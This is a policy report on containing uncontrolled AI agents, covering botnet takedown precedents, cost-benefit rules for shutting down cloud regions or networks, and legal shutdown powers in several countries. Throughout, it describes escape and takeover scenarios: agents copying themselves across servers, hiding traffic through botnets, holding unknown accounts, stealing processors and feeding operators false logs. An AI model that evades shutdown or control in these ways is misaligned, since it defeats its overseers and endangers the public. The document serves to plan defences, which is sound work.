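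The coalition regards keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet as its main success, but in April 2009 the author still managed to install fake anti-virus software on machines that had the newer version. The Rendon Group thinks the author may not have tried very hard to use the botnet, so some of the success may have been luck. Its report relies on interviews with 15 coalition members, who had an interest in seeing their work as worthwhile.

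ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) reports that containment lasted nearly a year and that the infection continued after it ended. A year after Conficker appeared, its earlier versions were still on between 5 and 13 million computers, which the coalition's members considered their biggest failure. The last version deleted itself in May 2009, according to the review, but left the network for direct updates in place.

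Police took a different approach to Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented out to install other malicious software. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that in January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure, including several hundred servers, then redirected the infected computers to police servers. The operation took about a week, but DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that it followed a two-year investigation.

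The police now controlled the channel that Emotet used for updates, so they could also remove Emotet from infected computers. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, a command sent through the captured servers uninstalled the software on 25 April, three months after the takeover. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly one million. This was a limited, real-world version of Vermeer's hunter, and the police didn't need to break into the computers because Emotet already accepted commands from the servers.

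Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that investigators had counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Owners had probably cleaned or replaced some machines in the meantime, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that 600,000 infections survived. But the uninstall command was aimed at Emotet, so other malicious programs that Emotet had installed could remain, and the command didn't stop anyone from building a similar botnet.

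Reuters' *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (2026) describes a recent example of such cooperation. In March 2026, the United States, Germany and Canada took down the infrastructure of four botnets. Most of the infected devices were internet-connected appliances and similar equipment. These would generally be too weak to run a capable AI model, but an agent could use them to hide where its traffic came from.

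The precedents apply best to agents that depend on a central model service. Cutting off that service would disrupt them much as losing its servers disrupted Emotet. An agent with its own weights wouldn't need a controller, so redirecting its messages might leave every copy running. It could also change tactics much faster than Conficker's author, who took weeks to respond to the coalition. The investigators' two years of preparation would be far too slow against a new agent, so contacts and technical arrangements need to be in place beforehand.

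### Lifting restrictions

The Rendon Group's report gives an example of containment ending before neutralisation. In late 2008, the loss of a hosting company's servers cut the controllers of a spam botnet called Srizbi off from their infected computers. The security firm FireEye then registered the addresses those computers would try next. This kept the controllers out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and they regained control of the botnet.

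An AI incident could restart when a cloud region reopens, because the region's software may automatically resume the jobs that were running when it closed. Gruetzemacher expects disabled agents to return in this way by default. He therefore proposes that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and suggests that AI datacentres may need a version designed for this purpose. A machine in this mode would start only the software that investigators need and leave all the waiting jobs off.

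Responders can reopen in stages, restoring what the machines depend on in an order that keeps at least one barrier in place. If they have cut both power and networks, they can restore power first while the machines remain disconnected. Gruetzemacher notes that if they have cut only power, they may want to disconnect the networks before restoring it. Staff can then reconnect the machines gradually, as in an operator's own restart, beginning with a small group that can reach only a short list of approved addresses.

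Essential services such as hospitals and payments should be restored before large AI clusters, because people need them more and most of their systems can't run a large model. Staff also have to check equipment that was offline during the restrictions. The Conficker worm could hide on USB drives, so companies that had cleaned their computers sometimes infected them again by plugging in an old drive. Backups and disconnected servers could preserve an AI agent in the same way.

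Even a careful search can't prove that no copy remains. Suppose investigators check 3,000 servers, chosen at random from a million, and find no copies. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one server in 1,000 has a copy, but nearly 1,000 copies could still remain. To have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining copy, they would need to check 950,000 servers. These figures also assume that investigators recognise every copy on the servers they check, which is optimistic if the agent has disguised its files.

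Responders therefore need a standard for reopening that doesn't require proof that every copy is gone. A practical standard is that they could detect a surviving copy and close the affected part again before the copy spread beyond it. They can test this with a harmless program that imitates the agent's behaviour. If nobody notices the program for six hours, and the real agent could make a new copy in one hour, the next group of machines should stay closed.

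Narrow restrictions are easier to keep in place while doubt remains. Few countries could keep a major cloud region closed for a year, but a filter on particular addresses can stay in place much longer. More than a year and a half after Conficker appeared, millions of computers were still infected, and the coalition was still blocking the addresses they tried to contact while almost everyone else used the internet as usual.

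## Deciding whether coordinated restrictions are worth their cost

Closing a cloud region or separating a country's network from the rest of the internet can do more damage than the incident that prompted it. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes setting the threshold for each class of measures at about the level of damage those measures would cause. For example, if a network shutdown would cost society $1 billion, responders shouldn't order it to stop an agent that threatens $50 million of harm.

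This is a useful first check, but it omits the chance that the alarm is false and the share of the harm that the measure would avert. Suppose a shutdown costs $1 billion and the incident threatens $1 billion of harm. The shutdown breaks even only if the incident is certainly real and the shutdown would prevent all of the harm. If there is a 50% chance that the incident is real, and the shutdown would avert 40% of the harm, it prevents an expected $200 million of harm. To break even, the threatened harm would have to be five times the cost of the shutdown.

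To guard against false alarms, Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before any Class 2 measure. But he keeps this requirement separate from the threshold, so responders can't weigh their confidence against the size of the harm. He also says measures become warranted once societal damage exceeds the threshold, which could be read to include damage already done. Restrictions can't undo past damage, so if an agent has destroyed $5 billion of data and then stopped for good, there is no reason to close a cloud region.

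### A fuller rule

Responders should restrict when

p × H × s > C

- **p** is the probability that the incident is real, meaning that an AI system is causing it and is still out of control.
- **H** is the further harm the incident would do if nobody acted.
- **s** is the share of that harm the measure would avert beyond what cheaper measures avert.
- **C** is the cost of the measure to everyone it affects.

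Gruetzemacher's rule is the special case in which p and s both equal 1. This example, with invented figures, applies the fuller rule to a hypothetical incident in which an agent seems to be copying itself between servers in one cloud region and may have reached other countries. Responders can ask hosting companies to close known accounts, then close the region for a day, then disconnect the national network for five days. Each measure adds to the ones before it.

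| | Close the cloud region | Separate the national network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the incident is real | 60% | 60% |
| Further harm if unchecked | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share averted by cheaper measures | 50% | 80% |
| Share averted with this measure added | 80% | 90% |
| Extra share averted | 30% | 10% |
| **Expected harm averted** | **$1.8 billion** | **$0.6 billion** |
| **Cost** | **$0.6 billion** | **$5 billion** |
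| Result | Worth it | Not worth it |

Gruetzemacher's rule would allow the separation because the threatened harm is twice the cost. But the cheaper measures already provide most of the separation's benefit, so comparing it with doing nothing could make it look more worthwhile than it is. In that comparison, if separation alone averted 90% of the harm, it would prevent an expected $5.4 billion in harm for $5 billion.

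The probabilities are guesses, so it helps to find how likely the incident must be to justify each restriction. Closing the region is worthwhile if the incident has more than a 20% chance of being real, so responders who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 80% can still agree to close it. Separating the network wouldn't be worthwhile even if the incident were certainly real, so rather than gather more evidence that it is, responders should investigate how much harm it could do and how well the less disruptive measures are working.

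For the most extreme incidents, the fuller rule can be much more permissive than Gruetzemacher. If an incident would do a hundred times as much harm as a measure that averts half of it, a 2% probability is enough to justify the measure. There is a good case for requiring a higher probability, because few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance, and a widespread shutdown would certainly hurt people while the catastrophe might not happen. But Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may not come quickly, so a government that always insists on it may never use these measures in time.

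### The value of waiting

Responders usually learn more if they wait, but the incident may spread in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that an agent is copying itself out of a group of datacentres, and that closing them would cost $100 million. If the agent is copying itself, the copies that have already left will do $10 million of harm even if the datacentres close now, and that figure doubles every hour they stay open. An investigation will settle whether the agent is copying itself, but nobody knows how long it will take.

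| Choice | Total cost if real | Total cost if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | $110 million | $100 million | $105 million |
| Investigate for 1 hour, then decide | $120 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Investigate for 3 hours, then decide | $180 million | $0 | $90 million |
| Investigate for 4 hours, then decide | $260 million | $0 | $130 million |
| Pause new server rentals for 4 hours while investigating, then decide | $118 million | $8 million | $63 million |

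Waiting avoids a needless closure half the time, which saves $50 million on average. The extra harm from waiting exceeds that saving after about three and a half hours. If responders were 90% sure at the start that the closure was needed, waiting would be worthwhile for only about an hour, because it would be much less likely to avoid a needless closure.

The last row shows a pause on rentals, assumed to cost $2 million an hour and stop the spread completely. Pausing is far better than closing at once or investigating for four hours without a pause. Even if the pause only lengthened the doubling time from one hour to four, the average cost would be $68 million. So when the evidence will take hours to arrive, responders should look for a cheap, reversible measure that slows the spread.

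A measure that is easy to lift may still have lasting effects. In November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for less than five hours, but cancellations continued for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Responders should count the disruption until services are back to normal, even if the restriction ends much sooner.

### What past shutdowns and outages cost

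That ground stop is one of the better guides to what an emergency restriction might cost. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that it cost travellers more than $1.9 billion, with about 20,000 cancellations and 35,000 delays over four days (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). The consultancy compared these with historical averages, so it didn't count disruption that would have happened on an ordinary weekend.

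The estimate excludes the airlines' own losses. The brokerage Bernstein put these at about $345 million for the four largest US airlines, with a likely range of $270 million to $430 million, according to The Business Times' *Top four US airlines could face US$345 million hit*. The investment firm Raymond James expected losses of more than $1 billion across nine US and Canadian airlines, as Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding* reports. None of these figures separates the effect of the order from the effect of the communications failure that prompted it, which would have disrupted flights anyway.

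Iran's 2026 shutdown is the closest precedent for separating a national network. After US and Israeli air strikes on 28 February, the authorities cut cross-border internet traffic to below 1% of its usual level, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. An official of Iran's chamber of commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated the cost of the first 48 days at $1.8 billion, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026), and later put the cost of 88 days at about $3.3 billion. Iran International calculated $6.2 billion to $7 billion for the same 88 days, using the chamber official's higher daily figure, which includes indirect losses.

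Both of NetBlocks' totals work out to about $37.4 million a day. The research firm Top10VPN used the same daily figure for an earlier Iranian blackout in January, according to Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). The agreement probably reflects a shared model more than independent measurements. Iran Press News (2026) notes that NetBlocks' tool produces hypothetical estimates based on an economy's size and dependence on the internet. Losses can also change as businesses adapt or run out of money, which a constant daily rate doesn't capture.

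These figures don't transfer directly to a richer country. An economy fifty times the size of Iran's that lost the same share of its output would lose nearly $1.9 billion a day, and it might lose a larger share if more of its companies depended on foreign cloud services. The losses could also rise sharply after a few days, once shops and factories used up their stocks. Iran's shutdown happened during a war, which makes it hard to tell which losses the shutdown caused.

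Exemptions for essential users may save less than governments expect. Iran let favoured institutions and businesses stay online, but a spokesman for its guilds argued that this made little sense while the businesses' customers remained offline. Any plan to exempt hospitals or payment companies would have to include the suppliers and customers they depend on.

The precedents also raise some doubt about how much harm a separation would avert. A September 2026 report by the telecoms company Vodafone found that network shutdowns often fail to achieve governments' aims. Context reports that during blackouts, people have turned to satellite internet and to apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. An agent might use the same routes, at least for short instructions. But these shutdowns were mostly meant to control people, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping software.

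Good cost figures for cloud outages are harder to find. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 disrupted email and other workplace services around the world for more than 24 hours, but IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) gives no estimate of what customers lost. A planned closure of a cloud region could be cheaper than an accidental outage of the same length if customers had time to move their work. But it could last much longer, because responders would need to trust the region before reopening it.

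### The outages of November 2026

The Microsoft outage and the ground stop came a day apart. Then, on 16 November, United Airlines had a system outage, and a problem at JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking. That evening the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on Fox News that AI could be responsible. He was relaying an unnamed technology contact's theory that programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems.

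Mullin offered no technical evidence for his theory that AI may have caused the outages (Outlook India, *US Outages 2026*, 2026). He also said he was 98% certain that they weren't cyberattacks. He said CISA had told him the outages were unrelated (IBTimes UK, *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory*, 2026). Hindustan Times' headline, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), made the theory sound firmer than it was.

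Investigators found ordinary faults. Microsoft traced its outage to a combination of a software defect it had introduced in July, a rise in traffic and a shortage of working servers. JPMorgan reported a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). At the FAA, a contractor installed a new router at a site in Arkansas, and the network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators hadn't yet established exactly why, but two days before Mullin's interview, the head of the FAA had said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

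Mullin didn't propose restricting AI, but if officials had acted on his theory by closing AI datacentres, they wouldn't have repaired the FAA's network and so would have averted none of the harm. The closure could also have diverted engineers from the real fault. If flights had happened to resume soon afterwards, officials might have concluded that the closure had worked.

AI may have contributed indirectly. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, says that AI models are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, which makes maintenance errors more likely. If so, the remedy would be to test software updates more carefully. Responders therefore need to know whether and how AI is involved.

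Symptoms alone are weak evidence that an uncontrolled AI system caused an outage. Suppose that 10 out of 2,000 large outages come from such a system and the other 1,990 from ordinary faults, and that a flood of connection attempts appears in 9 of the AI cases and 597 of the ordinary ones. The chance that an outage with such a flood has an AI cause is then 9 in 606, or about 1.5%, which is well below the minimum of 20% needed to justify the invented region closure.

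Specialists make this kind of mistake too. When the network company Cloudflare had a major outage in November 2025, its staff first suspected a massive attack, according to Windows Report's *Cloudflare CEO Apologises After Major Outage; Says It Wasn’t a Cyberattack* (2025). The cause was an internal change that had made a file too large for the company's software. Staff restored most traffic within about three hours by going back to an earlier version of the file.

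The FAA's response is a better model for an uncertain case. The FAA blocked the two sites that were sending inconsistent data, and the network became more stable. A narrow step like this limits the damage and tests the explanation. If responders suspect that an AI system is causing an outage, they could refuse its inference requests for a few minutes and see whether the symptoms change. If the symptoms don't change, AI could still be the cause, because programs that an agent had already started could keep running, but responders would have a reason to look elsewhere before closing a whole region.

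### Amodei's warning

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months by building a persistent botnet, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

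Many security specialists were unconvinced. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the variety of the internet's equipment is a defence because there is "no central switch to flip".

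An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses other people's devices, but a swarm also needs a capable model. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an open model needs processors that somebody has to supply. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". However, a swarm might steal the processors, and one of the open models that Air and colleagues tested needed only one processor.

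Others think that agents could do enormous damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions in damage, and that they could have a global impact by compromising only a few widely used software providers. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) notes that one faulty update from a security company disrupted airlines, hospitals and financial firms worldwide in 2024.

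Whether restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much damage agents could do, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage wouldn't require them to seize the entire internet. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The sceptics make a good case that a complete takeover is unlikely by September 2027, and Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how it would happen. The attack on Hugging Face is also limited evidence for his forecast, because OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards and, as Misra points out, its test environment was poorly secured.

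### Setting thresholds in advance

With the costs and extra shares from the invented example, responders would need at least the following probability that an incident is real.

| Further harm if unchecked | Close the cloud region | Separate the national network |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | Never worth it |
| $100 billion | 2% | 50% |
| $300 billion | 0.7% | 17% |

The rule should use the average harm from a real AI incident, rather than treating every incident as the worst imaginable by using Amodei's figure of $300 billion. With that figure, the 1.5% chance that a flood of connection attempts signals a real incident would be enough to close a cloud region, so officials could have justified closing one on 13 November because of a router. If only one in a hundred real incidents reached $300 billion and the others did little damage, the average harm would be about $3 billion. At a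 1.5% probability, the closure would then avert an expected $13.5 million in harm at a cost of $600 million.

Governments should therefore use the average harm from incidents that fit the evidence, and revise that estimate upwards when they learn something specific. They could agree beforehand which findings would count, such as an operator confirming that it can't stop its agents, or several cloud companies finding the same unauthorised program. Given Lee's point about computing, an unexplained rise in processor use could also count, because a very large swarm would need a great many processors. Together with one of the other findings, such a rise would be much better evidence than an outage.

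If a swarm depends on a commercial model or rented processors, cutting those off would probably prevent more harm than separating a network, with less disruption. The threshold for restricting computing should therefore be lower than for separating networks, unless responders know that the agents have their own model weights on machines no cloud company controls.

People who don't accept Amodei's timetable can still support preparing these measures. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* compares planning for unlikely failures to buying insurance before a flood. Suppose contact lists, drills and a tested way to pause server rentals cost $50 million a year and would save $10 billion in a major incident. They would be worth paying for if the chance of such an incident were above 0.5% a year, though closing a region would still require much stronger evidence.

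## Who has the authority to order restrictions

Thresholds agreed in advance are useful only if somebody has the legal power to act when an incident crosses them. Governments generally have clearer powers over who may sell or use an AI model than over the machines that run it. An order to withdraw a model works well when the developer runs every copy and obeys, but it does much less about copies on servers the developer doesn't control. Responders would most need the state's help with those copies.

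The table shows powers that already exist.

| | Withdraw a model | Close a datacentre | Restrict a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | The Commerce Department can cut off foreign users through export controls | A court can order it, but officials have no fast route through the electricity system | The President has wartime powers over communications, which nobody has tested on the internet |
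| **European Union** | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | National authorities can give cloud and datacentre companies binding instructions about security incidents | National governments decide, though internet providers may block traffic themselves to protect security |
| **United Kingdom** | No regulator has a power designed for frontier models | Ministers can make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days | A minister can have a network provider's services suspended |
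| **China** | Regulators can suspend a generative AI service | Local governments can close sites in an emergency | The State Council can approve restrictions in a particular region |

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for customers everywhere. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

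The order's legal basis is disputed. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that export controls traditionally govern transfers of sensitive technology, while this order applied to the mere use of a model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government also didn't publish the order, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the grounds. The administration lifted the ban after several weeks.

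The order shows that the US government can cut off customers' access to a hosted model within hours. But such an order would be poorly suited to most control incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI for an internal test, so a ban on foreign users could have left them running.

### Closing an American datacentre

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* asks what would happen if the government needed to stop the machines themselves. In this white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a datacentre's power quickly. They set out six steps that responders might try in turn:

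| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Datacentre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has itself been compromised |
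| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the building's owner | Responders miss one connection, or the law doesn't fit |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

A court order could override a datacentre operator's refusal at step 4, and Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if companies won't act. But an agent might copy itself elsewhere before the court process finished, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

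Their main example is a moderate-sized incident. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a colocation centre, a building where companies rent space for servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Everyone can identify the building, but the people technically able to stop the agent may not know they need to.

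Colgan and colleagues chose this case because officials might ignore legal obstacles if humanity were in danger. They also concede that a power cut probably wouldn't work against an agent that can move faster than officials can issue an order. Their conclusion about electricity therefore matters most for serious incidents that are still confined to known machines.

Existing powers to manage electricity shortages don't provide the authority needed to restrict datacentres during an AI incident. PJM, the largest US grid operator, has said it has no authority of its own to curtail power to datacentres, according to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot. Texas passed a law in 2025 that allows power cuts to datacentres, but The Spokesman-Review describes it as a response to strain on the grid, and an AI agent can attack a hospital when the grid has plenty of spare electricity.

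Responders might do better with a search warrant. In 2021, a federal court let the FBI remotely delete malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking each owner first. A similar warrant could help remove an agent's scripts or copies from American computers if investigators could identify them, but it wouldn't authorise a general shutdown.

The President's powers over networks are broader but more doubtful. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to the internet, and an accident at an American AI company wouldn't obviously qualify. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to force networks to disconnect as ill-suited, untested, or both.

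### Powers in the European Union

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

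These powers are substantial, but the Act sets no emergency timetable for using them. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments in place of an order. That seems reasonable when a developer has neglected its risk assessments, but it is much too slow for an agent that can establish a foothold in an hour.

The Commission's powers apply to models on the EU market. Research and testing before release generally fall outside the Act, so the Act may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A recall wouldn't remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

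If a finished AI product presents a risk, national authorities can order its supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can restrict it themselves if the supplier doesn't act. A different law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, lets national authorities give large cloud and datacentre companies binding instructions, with deadlines, to prevent or remedy a security incident. Lawmakers mainly had the companies' own security in mind, so it is unclear whether an authority could use this power against a customer's AI agent.

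### Powers in the United Kingdom and China

The UK has no frontier AI law, but its general emergency powers are unusually broad. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, health services or communications. The regulations must be urgently necessary and proportionate, but they could probably require a datacentre to close. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven days if Parliament doesn't approve them.

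Ministers have a narrower option for dealing with a single network company. The Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's services on grounds of public safety or national security. Ministers could use this power against a company that refused to disconnect an agent, though the company's other customers would lose their service too.

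In China, regulators can order a company to suspend a public generative AI service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The State Council, China's central government, can approve temporary network restrictions in a specific region to protect national security or public order. Local governments can close sites and stop dangerous business activities during certain emergencies, though it is less clear how an AI incident would fit the law's categories of emergency.

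China has gone further than the others in listing AI as a type of emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the plan lists them as an area that needs monitoring and prevention, which doesn't by itself give anyone the power to shut down a model.

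More detailed guidelines followed in September 2025. They sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide incident management into the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. China's broad powers over networks might let officials issue an order quickly, but they would still need to know which machines to stop.

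### What cloud providers can do without an order

A cloud company can often stop an agent without a government's permission. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement lets the company suspend an account immediately, on notice, if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to anyone else. Google Cloud's terms also allow emergency suspensions, but only to the smallest extent and for the shortest time needed. Suspension under these clauses is probably the fastest way for anyone other than the operator to intervene in a typical incident, because the cloud company both makes the decision and controls the machines.

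A cloud provider can suspend only its own customers, so stopping an agent with accounts at four providers requires four decisions. Each provider also needs a reason to connect a particular customer with the risk. A contract clause about a customer's dangerous use gives little support for closing a whole region, which would also cut off hospitals and shops that have done nothing wrong. A pause on new rentals is easier to justify because a company can usually decline new business, although it may still owe capacity to customers who have reserved it.

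The third limit is practical control. The owner of a colocation building can usually disconnect a tenant's power or network under the lease, but can't log in to the tenant's servers to stop one program. The model's developer can stop the program only if it runs the model itself. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but doesn't let the developer switch off the adapted agent.

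Licences could fill some of this gap. A developer could require customers who host a powerful model themselves to keep a tested shutdown procedure and a contact who can be reached at any hour, and to obey an emergency stop request while any dispute continues. A dishonest customer might ignore these terms, so they would help most when a company has lost control of an agent and wants to cooperate.

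### Proposals that are not yet law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the US government no new power to order a shutdown. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign. Auditors could still make the accord useful if they tested whether each company can stop its own agents.

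The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. For a system that earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

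The bill's coverage is much weaker than its penalties. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a powerful model in its first year on sale. The bill also excludes systems that aren't offered to others and incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion, which Lieu and his co-sponsor were responding to, began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

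The bill was still in committee on 26 November, and it expires if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Lieu, who will be one of the leaders of the new Democratic majority in the House, could reintroduce it. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that it is still unclear what form Congress's work on AI will take and that states may move faster.

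California published its own proposal on 16 November. Under it, state officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. California has no such power today, and the legislature would have to approve the plan.

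California's plan deals more directly with implementation than the federal bill does. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and have independent specialists test those procedures regularly. The developer would act first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. The plan's drafters acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

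### Incidents that cross borders

A government can usually give orders only to people and companies within its jurisdiction. The American order of June 2026 had a global effect because Anthropic controlled access to its models and chose to disable them everywhere. If another company had been running a copy in Singapore, Anthropic's shutdown would not have affected that copy, and Singapore's authorities would have had to deal with it.

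The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, and fines based on worldwide turnover give foreign developers a strong reason to comply. But it can't send officials to close a datacentre in Virginia. If a government deletes an agent from foreign servers without permission, the other country may treat the operation as an attack.

Gomez and colleagues' escalation thresholds could help governments decide when to call each other. They modelled their immediate triggers on international health rules, which require countries to report any case of certain diseases, such as smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. They think an immediate trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage.

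Existing AI laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. California's SB 53, for example, covers the theft of a model's weights only once the theft has caused harm, and by then copies of the weights may be in several countries.

The thresholds still need work. In the trial of ten incidents, an autonomous agent that pursued a misaligned strategy received only an "alert", the middle grade. The Hugging Face intrusion would also be hard to grade. Loss of the developer's control triggers immediate escalation, but OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. The definition of lost control should probably include cases where the developer doesn't know it needs to act, since its agents are just as free to do harm.

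Even a clear decision to escalate gives nobody the authority to act abroad, and governments still need a way to coordinate. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States could use it to warn China that an agent had reached Chinese servers and to share the addresses involved. Each government would still decide what to do on its own territory, and might suspect the other of exaggerating, or of concealing an attack of its own.

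### What officials did in exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises suggest that this suspicion could cause serious delay. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played the US President's senior security advisers.

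In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess could turn the most useful partner into an enemy. They could agree on some measures regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised.

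In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or how to coordinate with the companies that owned them. They also wanted a back channel to China, which the two governments have since begun to build.

These sessions are better evidence of what officials would need than of what they would do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth session. The third session consisted mostly of junior analysts. The agents in the scenario had already spread worldwide, so the sessions couldn't show whether an earlier, narrower response would have worked.

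*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of exercises in the same series, with ten sessions and 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. This differs from containing an agent because switching off the model wouldn't stop the virus.

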